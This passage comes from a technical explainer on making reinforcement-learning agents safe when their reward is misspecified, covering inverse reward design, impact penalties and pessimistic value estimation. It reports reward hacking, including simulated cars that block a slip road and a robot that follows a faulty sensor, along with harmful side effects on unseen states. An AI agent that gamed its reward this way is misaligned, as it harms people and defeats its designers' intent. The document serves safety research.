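P(w\*) is the prior, the robot's belief before it reads Alice's function, and φ̃ is the average list of feature counts that her function produces in training. Z(w\*) is the sum of the exponential term over every function she could have written. Without Z(w\*), the robot would favour weights that give all behaviour a high reward.

Computing Z exactly requires solving a planning problem for every possible reward function, so the researchers tested two approximations. One uses a random sample of reward functions. The other treats φ̃ as behaviour that Alice demonstrated β times and applies *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from observed behaviour.

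Suppose the robot can reach its target in four steps by crossing one lava cell, or in eight steps by a detour. Each step gives a reward of −1. Alice's function gives lava a weight of 0, and the robot considers two possible intended weights, 0 and −10. Her training map had no lava, so the lava count there is zero whatever weight she gives lava. The exponential term and Z are then the same for both candidates, so the robot's belief stays at the prior.

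The result is very different if the training map offered the same two routes. Suppose Alice could have written either 0 or −10 for lava, the robot always takes the route that earns the most reward under the function she wrote, and β = 1. If she intended −10, writing 0 would send the robot through the lava for a true return of −14, while writing −10 would earn −8. She would write 0 with probability e^−14 / (e^−14 + e^−8), or about 0.25%. If she intended 0, she would write it about 98% of the time. Once she has written 0, the probability that she intended −10 therefore falls from a prior of 50% to about 0.25%. The missing penalty is strong evidence that lava is harmless in this case, though it would be no evidence if the training map had contained no lava.

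### Choosing a route under uncertainty

The robot still has to turn this uncertainty into a route. The total reward for each option is:

| Route | Lava weight 0 | Lava weight −10 | Average if −10 has a 50% chance | Average if −10 has a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps through lava | −4 | −14 | −9 | −7 |
| Eight-step detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that takes Alice's function literally crosses the lava, because crossing scores −4 and the detour scores −8. A robot that plans with the average of the possible reward functions takes the detour if its prior is above 40% and crosses if it is below. Its safety therefore depends on a prior that cannot be checked against any training data. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reject averaging because it is equivalent to planning with a single mean reward function, which discards the uncertainty the robot has just computed.

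They use worst-case planning instead. The robot draws a set of weights {w_i} from its updated belief and picks the path with the best worst case:

ξ\* = argmax_ξ min_i w_i · φ(ξ)

In the example, the worst case is −14 for crossing and −8 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour whatever the prior, as long as the sample includes −10. If −10 has a 5% chance of coming up on each draw, a sample of ten will leave it out about 60% of the time, and the robot will then cross.

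The researchers found it more robust to take the minimum separately at each step. One draw that is right about lava is then enough to protect the robot from lava, even if that draw is wrong about other terrain. Taking the minimum over whole paths requires a single draw that captures the worst case for every type of terrain.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, and a bad choice of reference point can reverse the decision. If the robot measures both routes relative to the detour, crossing scores +4 or −6 and the detour scores 0, so the robot takes the detour. If it measures them relative to crossing, the detour scores −4 or +6 and crossing scores 0. The detour now has the lower worst-case score, so the robot drives into the lava.

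Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points. Using the starting state encourages the robot to stay where it is when it is very unsure. The average feature counts from training worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between their training and test maps. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

### The Lavaland experiments

The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a set of grid maps based on Alice's problem. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The measure was the share of test runs in which the robot entered at least one lava cell. There were four conditions:

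- **Side effects.** The robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava, but had never seen the lava indicator switched on.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot had two sensors with three indicators each. They agreed on everything in training, but one identified lava as grass and the other identified it as the target.
- **Raw observations.** The robot had no indicators. Each cell produced 50 noisy numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designed reward was a linear function fitted to 1,000 examples of known terrain, with values of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.
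- **Classifier features.** A classifier first labeled each cell as grass, dirt or target, and the designed reward applied to the label.

When given indicators, robots using inverse reward design avoided lava much more reliably than robots that took the reward literally. In the reward-hacking condition, rewards based on either sensor explained the training behaviour equally well, so the cautious robot went to the cell that both sensors identified as the target.

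The results with raw observations were similar, which is more impressive because nothing in the robot's input represented lava. Three kinds of terrain are too few to determine most combinations of the 50 weights. Reward functions that assign the same value to grass can therefore assign different values to lava, and worst-case planning avoids terrain where those values differ.

Both kinds of robot did worse with classifier features. The classifier had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava cell as the target, and the literal robot would then head for that cell. The cautious robot's inference became harder because the behaviour it had to explain came from planning over labels, which are a non-linear function of the raw numbers. It had to find a linear reward on those numbers that matched the behaviour, and also work out how uncertain that reward was. With raw observations, finding a matching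 reward was easy because the designed reward was already linear.

These results depend on the candidate rewards including one close to the intended reward. The researchers note that if the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue colour values, probably no linear function of those values would express what Alice wants, so they would not expect the method to work well.

### The pot of gold, and asking the designer

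Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object to their own method on the grounds that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a giant pot of gold. Suppose the unknown cell on the short route is equally likely to be worth −10 or +20. Crossing then earns −14 or +16, an average of 1, while the detour earns −8. A robot that plans for the worst case still takes the detour. The researchers expected that the robot would need to use its uncertainty to ask the designer further questions.

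Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) developed this idea in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, Alice builds a program to buy plane tickets. She adjusts its reward function until it picks the right flight from a training list, but forgets to penalise overnight flights because the program never wrongly chose one. Her function shows only which flight is best on that list. The method has her choose between two reward functions that would each buy a worse flight, one of them overnight. Her choice reveals a preference about overnight flights that she didn't reveal by picking the best flight.

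The program picks the question with the highest expected information gain. This favours questions whose answers it can't predict, unless they are unpredictable only because Alice is likely to answer at random. In tests with simulated answers, the program made better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five small questions, even when those questions were chosen at random. Choosing them actively improved the results further.

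In the terms used earlier, overnight flights were unvisited, since they were on Alice's training list, while lava is absent. Mindermann and colleagues ask all their questions about one training environment. If it contains no lava, two reward functions that differ only in their reward for lava produce the same behaviour there, so the robot learns nothing from Alice's choice between them.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addresses this by having the robot ask about environments it meets in use. The robot collects these into batches, asks questions about each batch, and plans cautiously in the meantime. With the single-environment method, the robot performed close to the best possible after about 50 questions but never fully identified the reward. With batches of five environments, it identified the reward after six questions, each answered once per environment,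 for 30 answers in total. It needed about 40 when each batch introduced features missing from earlier ones.

The robot's list of features already included the new ones, whose values had been zero. A kind of terrain that the robot's sensors can't distinguish would be harder to handle. A simulated person who knew the true reward gave all the answers, but real designers would find it difficult to compare reward functions.

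Liampas also compared ways of being cautious and found that subtracting the variance of the candidate rewards from their average worked better than taking the worst case of 10 or 100 draws. Both methods could produce what Liampas calls "blindness to success", where the robot stays in safe states and ignores its goal. With a very large penalty on variance, a robot could choose a harmful action with a known reward over an intended action with an uncertain one.

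### Newer methods for uncertain and incomplete rewards

Inverse reward design has to solve many planning problems, which limits it to small environments. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of that computation in the related problem of inferring a reward from demonstrations. Its network learns a probability distribution over Q-values and obtains rewards by rearranging the Bellman equation. This takes one step, while computing values from rewards requires solving the whole planning problem. The method learned to play two Atari games from raw pixels.

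A cautious planner also needs accurate uncertainty estimates. Bajgar and colleagues tested this on 100 random grids with five short demonstrations each. Their method's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time. An earlier fast method's intervals contained it only 52% of the time, so a planner using that method would often be overconfident.

Caution itself helped little in these tests. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100, planning for the average reward scored 70.8 under the true reward. Planning for the worst tenth of candidate rewards lowered that score to 66.9 and raised the score in those worst cases only from 49.0 to 49.7, a difference within the margin of error. The researchers also note that their network learns its uncertainty only where it has data, and they recommend training it on states outside the demonstrations too. For a state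 absent from all of that data, the network's uncertainty estimate is still an extrapolation.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designed reward and add a learned correction, g, at each step. A person compares runs by the trained agent with runs by a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. If the person prefers the run that the designed reward ranks lower, the method tries to lower the reward for steps in the other run before raising any rewards. If the person's preference matches the designed reward's ranking, the method keeps g close to zero.

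The method matched or beat every alternative in simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and a tomato-watering grid. The preferences it used were simulated from the true reward. In the traffic task, the original reward for average speed had led automated cars to block a slip road so that nobody could join the motorway.

The agent shows that fault in simulation, where a person can see it. Alice's robot never drives into lava in training, so no comparison would reveal the missing penalty. The correction is also a neural network, and no data would support its output on lava.

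Two methods from 2026 take other approaches. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* extends the worst-case idea to training, where the agent learns against a whole set of plausible reward functions that are sufficiently correlated with the true one. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* weakens learning updates where the designed reward is likely to be wrong. Its measure of misalignment is the average gap between designed and intended reward over the states that a policy visits. A policy that never meets lava in training can score perfectly on this measure, however large the gap on lava is. (Some researchers estimate the reward's uncertainty by training several reward models and checking where they disagree.)

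### Learning side effects from feedback

A designer can also leave the main reward alone and have the agent learn a separate penalty for harm. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) uses the example of a robot that dirties a rug while pushing a box across a room. The robot's task comes first, but the user allows some *slack*, the amount of task performance the robot may give up to avoid harm. If the shortest route takes 20 steps and the best route around the rug takes 23, avoiding the rug needs a slack of 3. If the detour took 200 steps, the user might prefer to let the robot cross the rug.

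The robot learns the penalties from people, who can state the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions, approve or reject actions, correct the robot as it works, or demonstrate the task. A model then predicts penalties for situations that nobody has judged. In simulations on 15-by-15 grids, mild harm carried a penalty of 5 and severe harm a penalty of 10.

With 500 randomly chosen questions, exact penalties and strict approval both reduced harm substantially. Corrections needed less feedback but required someone to watch the robot constantly. Demonstrations were less reliable because they gave no information about states the demonstrator didn't visit. When no route could avoid harm, the researchers set the slack at 15% of the expected cost of the task.

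The approach fails if the robot's description of the world leaves out a feature that matters. When the researchers removed the floor type from the state, pushing a box over a rug looked the same to the robot as pushing it over bare floor. The robot received conflicting feedback about what seemed to be one situation, and learned poorly. Alice's robot has the same problem if its classifier labels lava as dirt.

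The researchers also tried changing the environment instead of the robot. In the box-pushing simulation, a person who had watched at most five runs could choose a change that prevented the damage without altering the robot's route, such as covering the rug with a protective sheet. This works even when every route crosses the rug. But both approaches are for harm that people can tolerate while they find out about it. The researchers exclude catastrophic side effects, and Alice would lose her robot the first time it crossed lava.

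### Penalising impact in general

An *impact penalty* is meant to discourage harm that nobody has identified. The simplest version penalises any difference between the current state and the starting state, but it treats moving a crate the same as wedging it permanently in a corner. *Relative reachability*, proposed by Krakovna and colleagues, compares the states an agent can still reach with those it could have reached from a baseline, such as doing nothing. Breaking a vase carries a large penalty because the agent can no longer reach any state where the vase is intact. But the computation required grows with the square of the number of states, and the measure can also penalise changes that people want.

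*Attainable utility preservation* looks at whether the agent could still achieve other goals. The designer supplies one or more auxiliary reward functions, which need not resemble the intended reward, and the agent learns a Q-function Q_i for each. It then trains on

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · average of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If breaking a vase lowers an auxiliary value from 6 to 2, then with λ = 1 the penalty is 4, and a shortcut that saves one point is not worth it. The idea is that irreversible damage tends to make many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer failed to write down.

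In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested this in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain cells. Its reward ignores green cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed them. Their single auxiliary reward came from a network trained to compress images that the agent had collected by moving at random.

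On the simplest building task, the agent that used attainable utility preservation caused 28% as many side effects as an ordinary agent with no penalty. In a version with more green cells, it caused 63% as many and earned less reward. On a task with randomly appearing cells, it caused 39% as many and earned 11% more reward. It helped least on a task that involved removing cells, where it caused about three quarters as many side effects as the ordinary agent. An agent penalised for any change from the starting state protected green cells better on some tasks but earned less reward, and on the task with random cells it usually earned none. Raising λ too far made the attainable utility preservation agent stop moving.

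### Impact penalties in unseen states

If its value estimates are accurate, attainable utility preservation would keep Alice's robot out of the lava even though her reward function leaves lava out. Suppose an auxiliary value is 6 if the robot waits and 0 if lava destroys it. With λ = 1, entering the lava carries a penalty of 6, which outweighs the 4 points the robot gains by skipping the detour. This works even if Alice never foresaw lava as a harm, as long as the robot's estimates reflect that lava would end its run.

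A robot that has never met lava has to estimate the penalty with a learned Q-function, which computes both values from the same unfamiliar image. If the network estimates 6 for waiting and 5.8 for driving into the lava, the penalty is only 0.2 and the robot crosses. Kang and colleagues found that the outputs of prediction networks drift towards a constant on unfamiliar images. If the Q-function's outputs do the same, the penalty could shrink towards zero just where the robot needs it. Nobody has shown that auxiliary value networks behave this way on unfamiliar terrain, but the formula does not prevent it.

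The SafeLife results are only partial evidence about how agents behave in states they never saw in training. In the main comparison, Turner and colleagues tested agents on the environments used to train them. They also varied the number of training environments, up to a new one for every episode. Side effects tended to increase with that number, but their agents still caused fewer than ordinary agents did in every setting. This is good evidence about new arrangements of familiar cells, but little evidence about a new kind of cell whose effects the agent has never experienced.

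Saisubramanian and colleagues adapted relative reachability to their own simulations and also found that it depended on accurate learning. An agent using the adapted penalty sometimes did about as well as one that knew every harm in advance if it had a perfect model of side effects, but it performed poorly with a model learned from feedback, however much feedback it received. An impact penalty can make up for a harm that the designer forgot to list, but the agent still has to predict what its action will destroy, and in an unseen state that prediction can be as wrong as the reward estimate the penalty was meant to correct.

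## The view that unknown states should be valued pessimistically

Alice's robot has to estimate the value of lava it has never seen, whatever reward function she writes and whatever impact penalty she adds. Researchers who favour pessimism think the robot should make this estimate differently, by treating poorly known states as bad and not acting on high estimates that have no data behind them. This could protect the robot even if Alice's reward function left lava out, because the robot has never collected a reward on lava and so has no data to support a high value.

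An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated, and overestimating lava does far more harm than underestimating a shortcut. Lowering the estimates backed by the least data addresses both problems, but only if the reduction is large enough to change the decision. The robot takes the direct route if it predicts a reward above −4.42 for the lava square. If its network predicts −1.5, halfway between the rewards for dirt and grass, the robot has to subtract at least 2.92 before it will take the detour. Pessimistic methods differ mainly in how they choose the amount to subtract.

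### Lower confidence bounds

One approach reduces an estimate more when the agent has less data. Suppose the robot's records contain 100 trips along a dirt road, with an average reward of 1.0, and a single trip along a forest track, with a reward of 2.0. If the reward for a trip has a standard deviation of 1, the average of N trips has a standard error of 1/√N, which is 0.1 for the road and 1 for the track. A robot that compares only the averages takes the track. A *lower confidence bound* subtracts a multiple of the standard error from each average. With a multiple of two, the road scores 0.8 and the track 0, so the robot takes the road.

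Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, point out that this penalty is an exploration bonus with its sign flipped. An exploring agent would add the two standard errors, score the road at 1.2 and the track at 4.0, and take the track to learn more about it, but an offline agent can't gather new data.

The benefit of subtracting is easiest to see with a single decision. Let μ̂(a) be the estimated reward of action a, μ(a) the true reward, and Γ(a) a margin of error wide enough to hold for every action at once. The agent picks the action â with the highest μ̂ − Γ. If a\* is the best action, then

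μ(â) ≥ μ̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ μ̂(a\*) − Γ(a\*) ≥ μ(a\*) − 2Γ(a\*)

The first and last steps use the margin of error, and the middle step holds because â has the highest lower bound. The agent therefore loses at most 2Γ(a\*), which depends only on how well the records cover the best action. If the road is best and its margin is 0.2, the loss is at most 0.4. For an agent that maximises plain averages, the same reasoning gives a limit of Γ(a\*) + Γ(â), and â may be the action with the fewest records. If that agent picks the track, whose margin is 2, the limit is 2.2.

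Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) reach a similar conclusion about whole policies in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*. To guarantee a good choice, a method without pessimism may need data that is informative about every policy it could choose, whereas a pessimistic method can do well without such data.

Jin and colleagues extend the argument to a run of H steps. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts Γ, and picks the action with the highest result. The difference between the best policy's total reward and the agent's is then at most

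2 · (Γ at step 1 + Γ at step 2 + … + Γ at step H)

where each Γ is an average over the states and actions that the *best* policy would go through. Badly covered paths elsewhere do not enter the sum.

To calculate the penalty Γ, they assume that a known list of features describes each state and action, and that rewards and transitions are linear in those features. If each terrain has its own feature, equal to 1 on that terrain and 0 elsewhere, the penalty is β/√(N + 1), where N is the number of records with that terrain at that step and β is a scaling factor. A terrain with 99 records has a penalty of β/10, and lava, with none, has the full β. If the records cover the best policy's path, the upper bound on the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded runs. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on this by more than factors that depend on the number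 of features and steps.

The records may leave out any number of states, but an action in a given state must have the same distribution of results in the records as in deployment. A test field without lava can meet this condition if grass and dirt behave the same there as in deployment. Γ must also be a valid margin everywhere, including where there are no data, which is harder to satisfy. In the linear case, the proof derives this from the features. If Alice's classifier labels lava as dirt, the robot subtracts only the small penalty suited to well-known dirt, and the guarantee no longer applies. The theory also assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so the size of the worst outcome is known. The guarantee limits the average loss, so it does not rule out a catastrophe rare enough to add little to that average.

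### Conservative Q-learning

A deep network has no count of similar records to divide by, and its uncertainty is hard to estimate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the estimate altogether by changing what the network minimises in training:

α · (average Q of actions drawn from μ − average Q of recorded actions) + ½ · average of (Q − target)²

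The usual squared term fits the value of each recorded action to its learning target. The first term in the bracket lowers the values of actions drawn from μ, a distribution that favours actions with the highest current estimates. The second raises the values of recorded actions back up, so the reduction falls mainly on actions the data don't support. The factor α sets the strength of both bracketed terms. All the averages are over recorded states.

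In one common version, the first term is log Σ exp Q(s, a), a smooth approximation of the maximum. In the earlier example, a careful driver always steered around a ditch. Suppose that at one square the network assigns 8 to the recorded steering, which is correct, and 12 to driving into the ditch. The smooth maximum is log(e^12 + e^8) = 12.02, so the bracket equals 12.02 − 8 = 4.02. The downward pressure on each action's value is proportional to that action's share of the sum of exponentials, which is 98% for driving into the ditch. Once the value of that action has dropped to 4, its share is 2% and the pressure is almost gone. The bracket also pushes the value of steering up, but the squared term holds it near its target.

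Kumar and colleagues proved that with the downward term alone, and a large enough α, no estimate at a recorded state exceeds the true value. With the upward term added, this guarantee holds only for the average over the policy's actions at each recorded state, and the estimate for an individual action may be too high. Kumar and colleagues prefer this version because it underestimates less. The basic proofs assume that values are stored in a table and that the records include every action at each recorded state. They don't cover the ditch, which nobody drove into, although the penalty still lowers its value. Other proofs cover linear functions and some idealised networks, but not deep networks in general.

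On three datasets for a simulated hopping robot, conservative Q-learning underestimated the true return by between 7 and 43, while the version without the upward term underestimated it by between 23 and 157. Performance improved most with mixed data. On Walker2d robot records from both a random policy and an expert, conservative Q-learning scored 91.1, and no earlier method in the comparison scored above 2.7. With records from a single policy, it usually scored about as well as the best earlier method. The penalty is still a standard component. *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025), for example, uses it to train teams of agents offline.

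Conservative Q-learning penalizes unfamiliar actions in familiar states, which leaves a gap when the state is unfamiliar, as with lava. Kumar and colleagues note that their kind of training never needs the value of a state outside the records, but the finished policy may still reach one. The robot learns not to leave a familiar road for the ditch. When its camera shows lava ahead, however, the state is new, and training has done nothing to lower the network's output for it.

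### Assuming the worst among plausible worlds

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, set out to prevent failures that nobody has thought of, in environments where the agent may never see the same state twice. Their agent is idealised and has unlimited computing power. It starts with a huge collection of world models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the entire history so far, and it updates its belief in each model by Bayes' rule. It then takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, and follows the policy whose worst-case value across those models is highest.

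Suppose the robot has four models of the ground ahead. Values run from 0 to 1.

| World model | Belief | Value of crossing | Value of detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava is harmless | 60% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Lava slows the robot | 30% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Touching lava ends all reward | 8% | 0 | 0.7 |
| All reward is about to end anyway | 2% | 0 | 0 |

With β = 0.85, the robot considers only the first two models and crosses. With β = 0.95, it also considers the third, so crossing has a worst case of 0 and the robot takes the detour. With β = 0.99, it considers all four, and both routes have a worst case of 0.

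In that last situation the agent defers to a *mentor*, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. It also defers at other times, because a purely pessimistic agent would learn little. At each step it samples one world model and one model of the mentor's behaviour from its beliefs, and estimates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action.

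The main theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as the robot touching lava. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably go its entire lifetime without being the first to cause E. Nobody has to describe E to the agent or know that it is bad. The theorem assumes that a program can detect E within set limits of time and memory, and that the true world is among the agent's models.

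The proof pairs the true world with an imaginary one that behaves identically until E happens, after which every reward is 0. Until then, both worlds produce the same observations, so no evidence can make the agent favour the true one. If β is high enough, the imaginary world stays among the models the agent considers, and any action that would immediately cause E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then picks another action, or defers if every option is worth 0.

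Cohen and Hutter's bound on the probability that the agent respects the precedent simplifies to

1 − (1 − β) / w

where w is the agent's initial belief in the double. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk to 1% requires a β of at least 0.99999999. A period in which the mentor makes every decision can help, because the agent's belief in the true world and its double may grow before it takes over. The bound applies to each event separately. For a fixed β, it gives useful protection only against events whose doubles have enough initial belief, and if the agent's beliefs favour simple models, these are events with a short description.

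Cohen and Hutter also proved that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. One of their examples shows the agent doing more than imitating. The mentor tosses a coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives a reward of ½. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

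Nobody can run this agent with a rich set of models, since it would have to plan in an enormous number of worlds at every step. The performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to reach that performance. The safety result also depends on the mentor, because once the mentor has caused an event, the event has a precedent and the theorem no longer covers it.

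### Training against the worst of several reward models

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) uses an *ensemble* as a practical substitute for the collection of worlds. An ensemble is a set of neural networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different order. Each network predicts rewards. Their predictions are nearly identical on familiar inputs but often differ on unfamiliar ones. The spread of their predictions is a rough measure of *epistemic uncertainty*, which is uncertainty from a lack of data rather than from chance in the environment.

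The algorithm then trains the policy by *k-of-N* optimisation. In each round, it draws N networks from the ensemble, finds the k under which the current policy would earn least, and adjusts the policy to do better under those k. When k equals N, it optimises for the average across the N networks. When k is 1 and N is large, it comes close to planning for the worst case.

In their first experiment, an agent saw handwritten digits and chose among eleven actions. Ten of the actions each named a digit and gave a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. The eleventh, which can stand for asking for help, always gave 0.25. When the researchers then showed pictures of clothing to an agent that relied on one network, it asked for help less than 2% of the time.

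Suppose ten networks are given a picture of a boot and predict these rewards for calling it a five: 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1. They all predict 0.25 for asking for help, because that reward never varied in training and the simplest way to fit a constant is to output it for every picture. The ten predictions for "five" average 0.4, so an agent that uses all of them would answer "five". The five lowest average 0.1, so a 5-of-10 agent would ask for help.

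With 2,000 networks and the 1-of-20 setting, the agent asked for help on 89% of clothing images and 68% of letters when it optimised for each image separately. Many of the letters it tried to classify look like digits, such as *o* and *s*. It asked for help on only 2% of new digits, and every agent classified at least 96% of them correctly. When one policy had to cover all the clothing images, the 1-of-20 agent asked for help on only 29% of them. A network that is among the worst for the whole set may still predict a fairly high reward for a particular boot. Worst-case planning over whole paths had the same weakness in Lavaland.

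The method appears to have learned more than to fall back on one safe action. In a harder version of the task, asking for help earned a reward of 0.05 when a signal showed that help was available, and otherwise carried the same penalty as the worst wrong answer. When shown clothing, the cautious agents asked for help if it was available and otherwise named digits with smaller penalties for a mistake.

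The researchers also built a small driving world. In training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road, and the penalty for hitting one was twice the car's speed. When obstacles later appeared on the road itself, the agents that used average predictions almost always drove at full speed. The more cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, and at lower speeds. Some of the networks had generalised from obstacles in the ditch to obstacles on the road, and the cautious agents gave those networks more weight. The algorithm assumes that the agent knows how its actions move it from state to state, so only the reward is uncertain. This version stored its policy in a table.

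### Plants, cacti and hidden rewards

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) studies agents that can't always see the rewards they earn. For example, a robot that waters plants may get feedback only while its owner is at home, although its watering matters just as much when the owner is away. In the paper's 10-by-10 grid, the agent receives a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one, and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. The agent trains a neural network on the rewards it can see and uses the network's predictions as its reward everywhere.

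In a first test, the agent could view its reward at any step for a penalty of 0.2. With a reward network, it learned the task and then stopped viewing its rewards. An agent that counted hidden rewards as zero kept viewing them all the time, and one that discarded steps with hidden rewards viewed its reward whenever it watered a plant.

The researchers then made rewards visible only in the left half of the room. No amount of experience could show the agent whether plants on the right needed water, so in the formal theory this problem has no solution. The network generalized from plants on the left to those on the right, and the agent watered both properly. The network's average squared error was 1.004 times as large where rewards were hidden as where they were visible, so it was about equally accurate in both halves.

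Next they put four cacti in the right half. Watering a cactus carries a penalty of 1, but the agent never sees it. The agent's input identifies an ordinary plant by the code [1, 1, 0] and a cactus by [0, 1, 1], so it could tell them apart. It still watered dry cacti about as often as dry plants. The generalisation that had worked for ordinary plants now caused harm, and the agent could not have learned from the visible rewards that watering cacti was harmful.

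The error ratio in this world was 2.05 billion, which makes the failure look more extreme than it is. Rewards here stay between −1 and 1, so the error on cacti can't be enormous. The ratio is huge because the network's predictions had become almost perfect on the left half, where rewards are visible. For example, a squared error of 0.2 where rewards are hidden and 0.0000000001 where they are visible gives a ratio of 2 billion. Further training on the left half raises the ratio even if the predictions for cacti don't change. The reported margin of error is more than 30,000 times the ratio, so the ratio shows that the network failed to generalise but not by how much. The watering counts are better evidence of the harm.

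The botanical garden experiment tests whether pessimism helps. The visible half contained plants and cacti, and the hidden half also had four plants with codes the agent had never seen. The researchers trained 500 reward networks. In each of 50 rounds, the method drew ten of them and averaged their k lowest predictions. The agent then learned from the average over all rounds. The table gives the number of waterings per run.

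| Plant | One network | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, visible half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, hidden half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| Novel, [1, 0, 0] | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Novel, [1, 1, 1] | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Novel, [0, 1, 0] | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

No agent ever watered the other two novel plants. The plant coded [1, 0, 0] was dangerous for the single-network agent, which watered it more often than ordinary plants in the visible half. Its code is the exact opposite of a cactus's, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that the network therefore treated it as a kind of super-plant. The 1-of-10 agent cut this watering to about a fifth and watered ordinary plants more than the single-network agent did.

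Much of that improvement came from averaging many networks. The 10-of-10 agent, which does this without any pessimism, had already reduced the watering from 4.01 to 1.23. The single network's confidence interval runs from 0.81 to 8.02, which suggests that its result depended heavily on the random start, and averaging reduces that dependence. Going from 10-of-10 to 1-of-10 lowered the watering of novel plants by a further 39%, while the watering of ordinary plants fell by about 12%. Pessimism was therefore selective, but its own contribution was modest. The experiment measures the agent's caution, but it doesn't show whether water would have hurt the novel plants.

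### When the networks agree and are wrong

An ensemble lowers an estimate only where its networks disagree. Kumar and colleagues tested ensembles of value networks on their three hopping-robot datasets, using the lowest prediction in each ensemble as the estimate. The estimates were too high by between 3.7 million and 26 trillion with two networks, and still too high by between about 2,500 and 885,000 with 20.

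Defenders of k-of-N can answer that those networks learned values by bootstrapping, so each one's targets contained estimates unsupported by data. Reward networks learn directly from observed rewards, so their errors don't multiply in that way. But if every reward network in the ensemble drifts towards the same average on unfamiliar images, as Kang and colleagues' results suggest they might, their predictions for lava will agree closely even if they are wrong, and the ensemble will look confident.

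In the digit experiment, the networks all predicted a reward of 0.25 for help because that reward had never varied, and their agreement made help attractive. The same kind of agreement could cause trouble if driving forward had always been harmless in Alice's training field, because her networks could all predict that it is harmless on lava too. In the driving world, the agent had already been penalized for hitting obstacles in the ditch, and in the botanical garden it had seen the penalty for watering a cactus, so both ensembles had examples of a related harm. Alice's robot has no such example, and the original cactus world offered only the penalties for wet plants and spilled water.

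Caution also depends on how well the ensemble has learned the reward for the safe option. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the digit rewards and trained on 1% of the images, more pessimistic settings no longer led to more requests for help. The networks had too little data to learn that asking for help gave a steady reward. With 10% of the images, more pessimistic settings again led to more requests, and the effect was stronger than with the full set.

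Cohen and Hutter's agent is designed so that its models cannot all wrongly agree that an event is safe. For every event within its limits, its collection includes a model in which that event ends all reward, whatever the data. Trained networks offer no such guarantee, because each is just whatever training produced. A designer could deliberately add dissenting models to a practical method, but would then have to choose which unfamiliar things those models treat as dangerous, and pessimism was supposed to make that foresight unnecessary.

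### When pessimism stops the agent

A robot that expects the worst of everything unfamiliar may not move at all. It will also miss unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as the pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worried about, and if it never explores, it can't find out that it was wrong. Cohen and Hutter themselves cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

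For offline agents, theory provides a partial answer. Under Jin and colleagues' assumptions, a pessimistic agent loses little if its records cover the best policy's path, however many other paths it avoids. If the records don't cover that path, the agent may do much worse than the best policy, but so may any other method with the same records. This result is more reassuring for a hospital with years of varied data than for Alice, if every route to the target runs through terrain that her robot has never seen.

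Researchers have also tried to remove unnecessary pessimism. The upward term in conservative Q-learning does this for actions that the data support. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also change the learning target so that it uses longer stretches of recorded rewards and relies less on estimates. This keeps values closer to those of the policy that collected the data. Kim and Oh show that their method reduces excessive pessimism and performs at least as well as that policy. On a standard set of benchmarks, it consistently beat methods with one-step targets.

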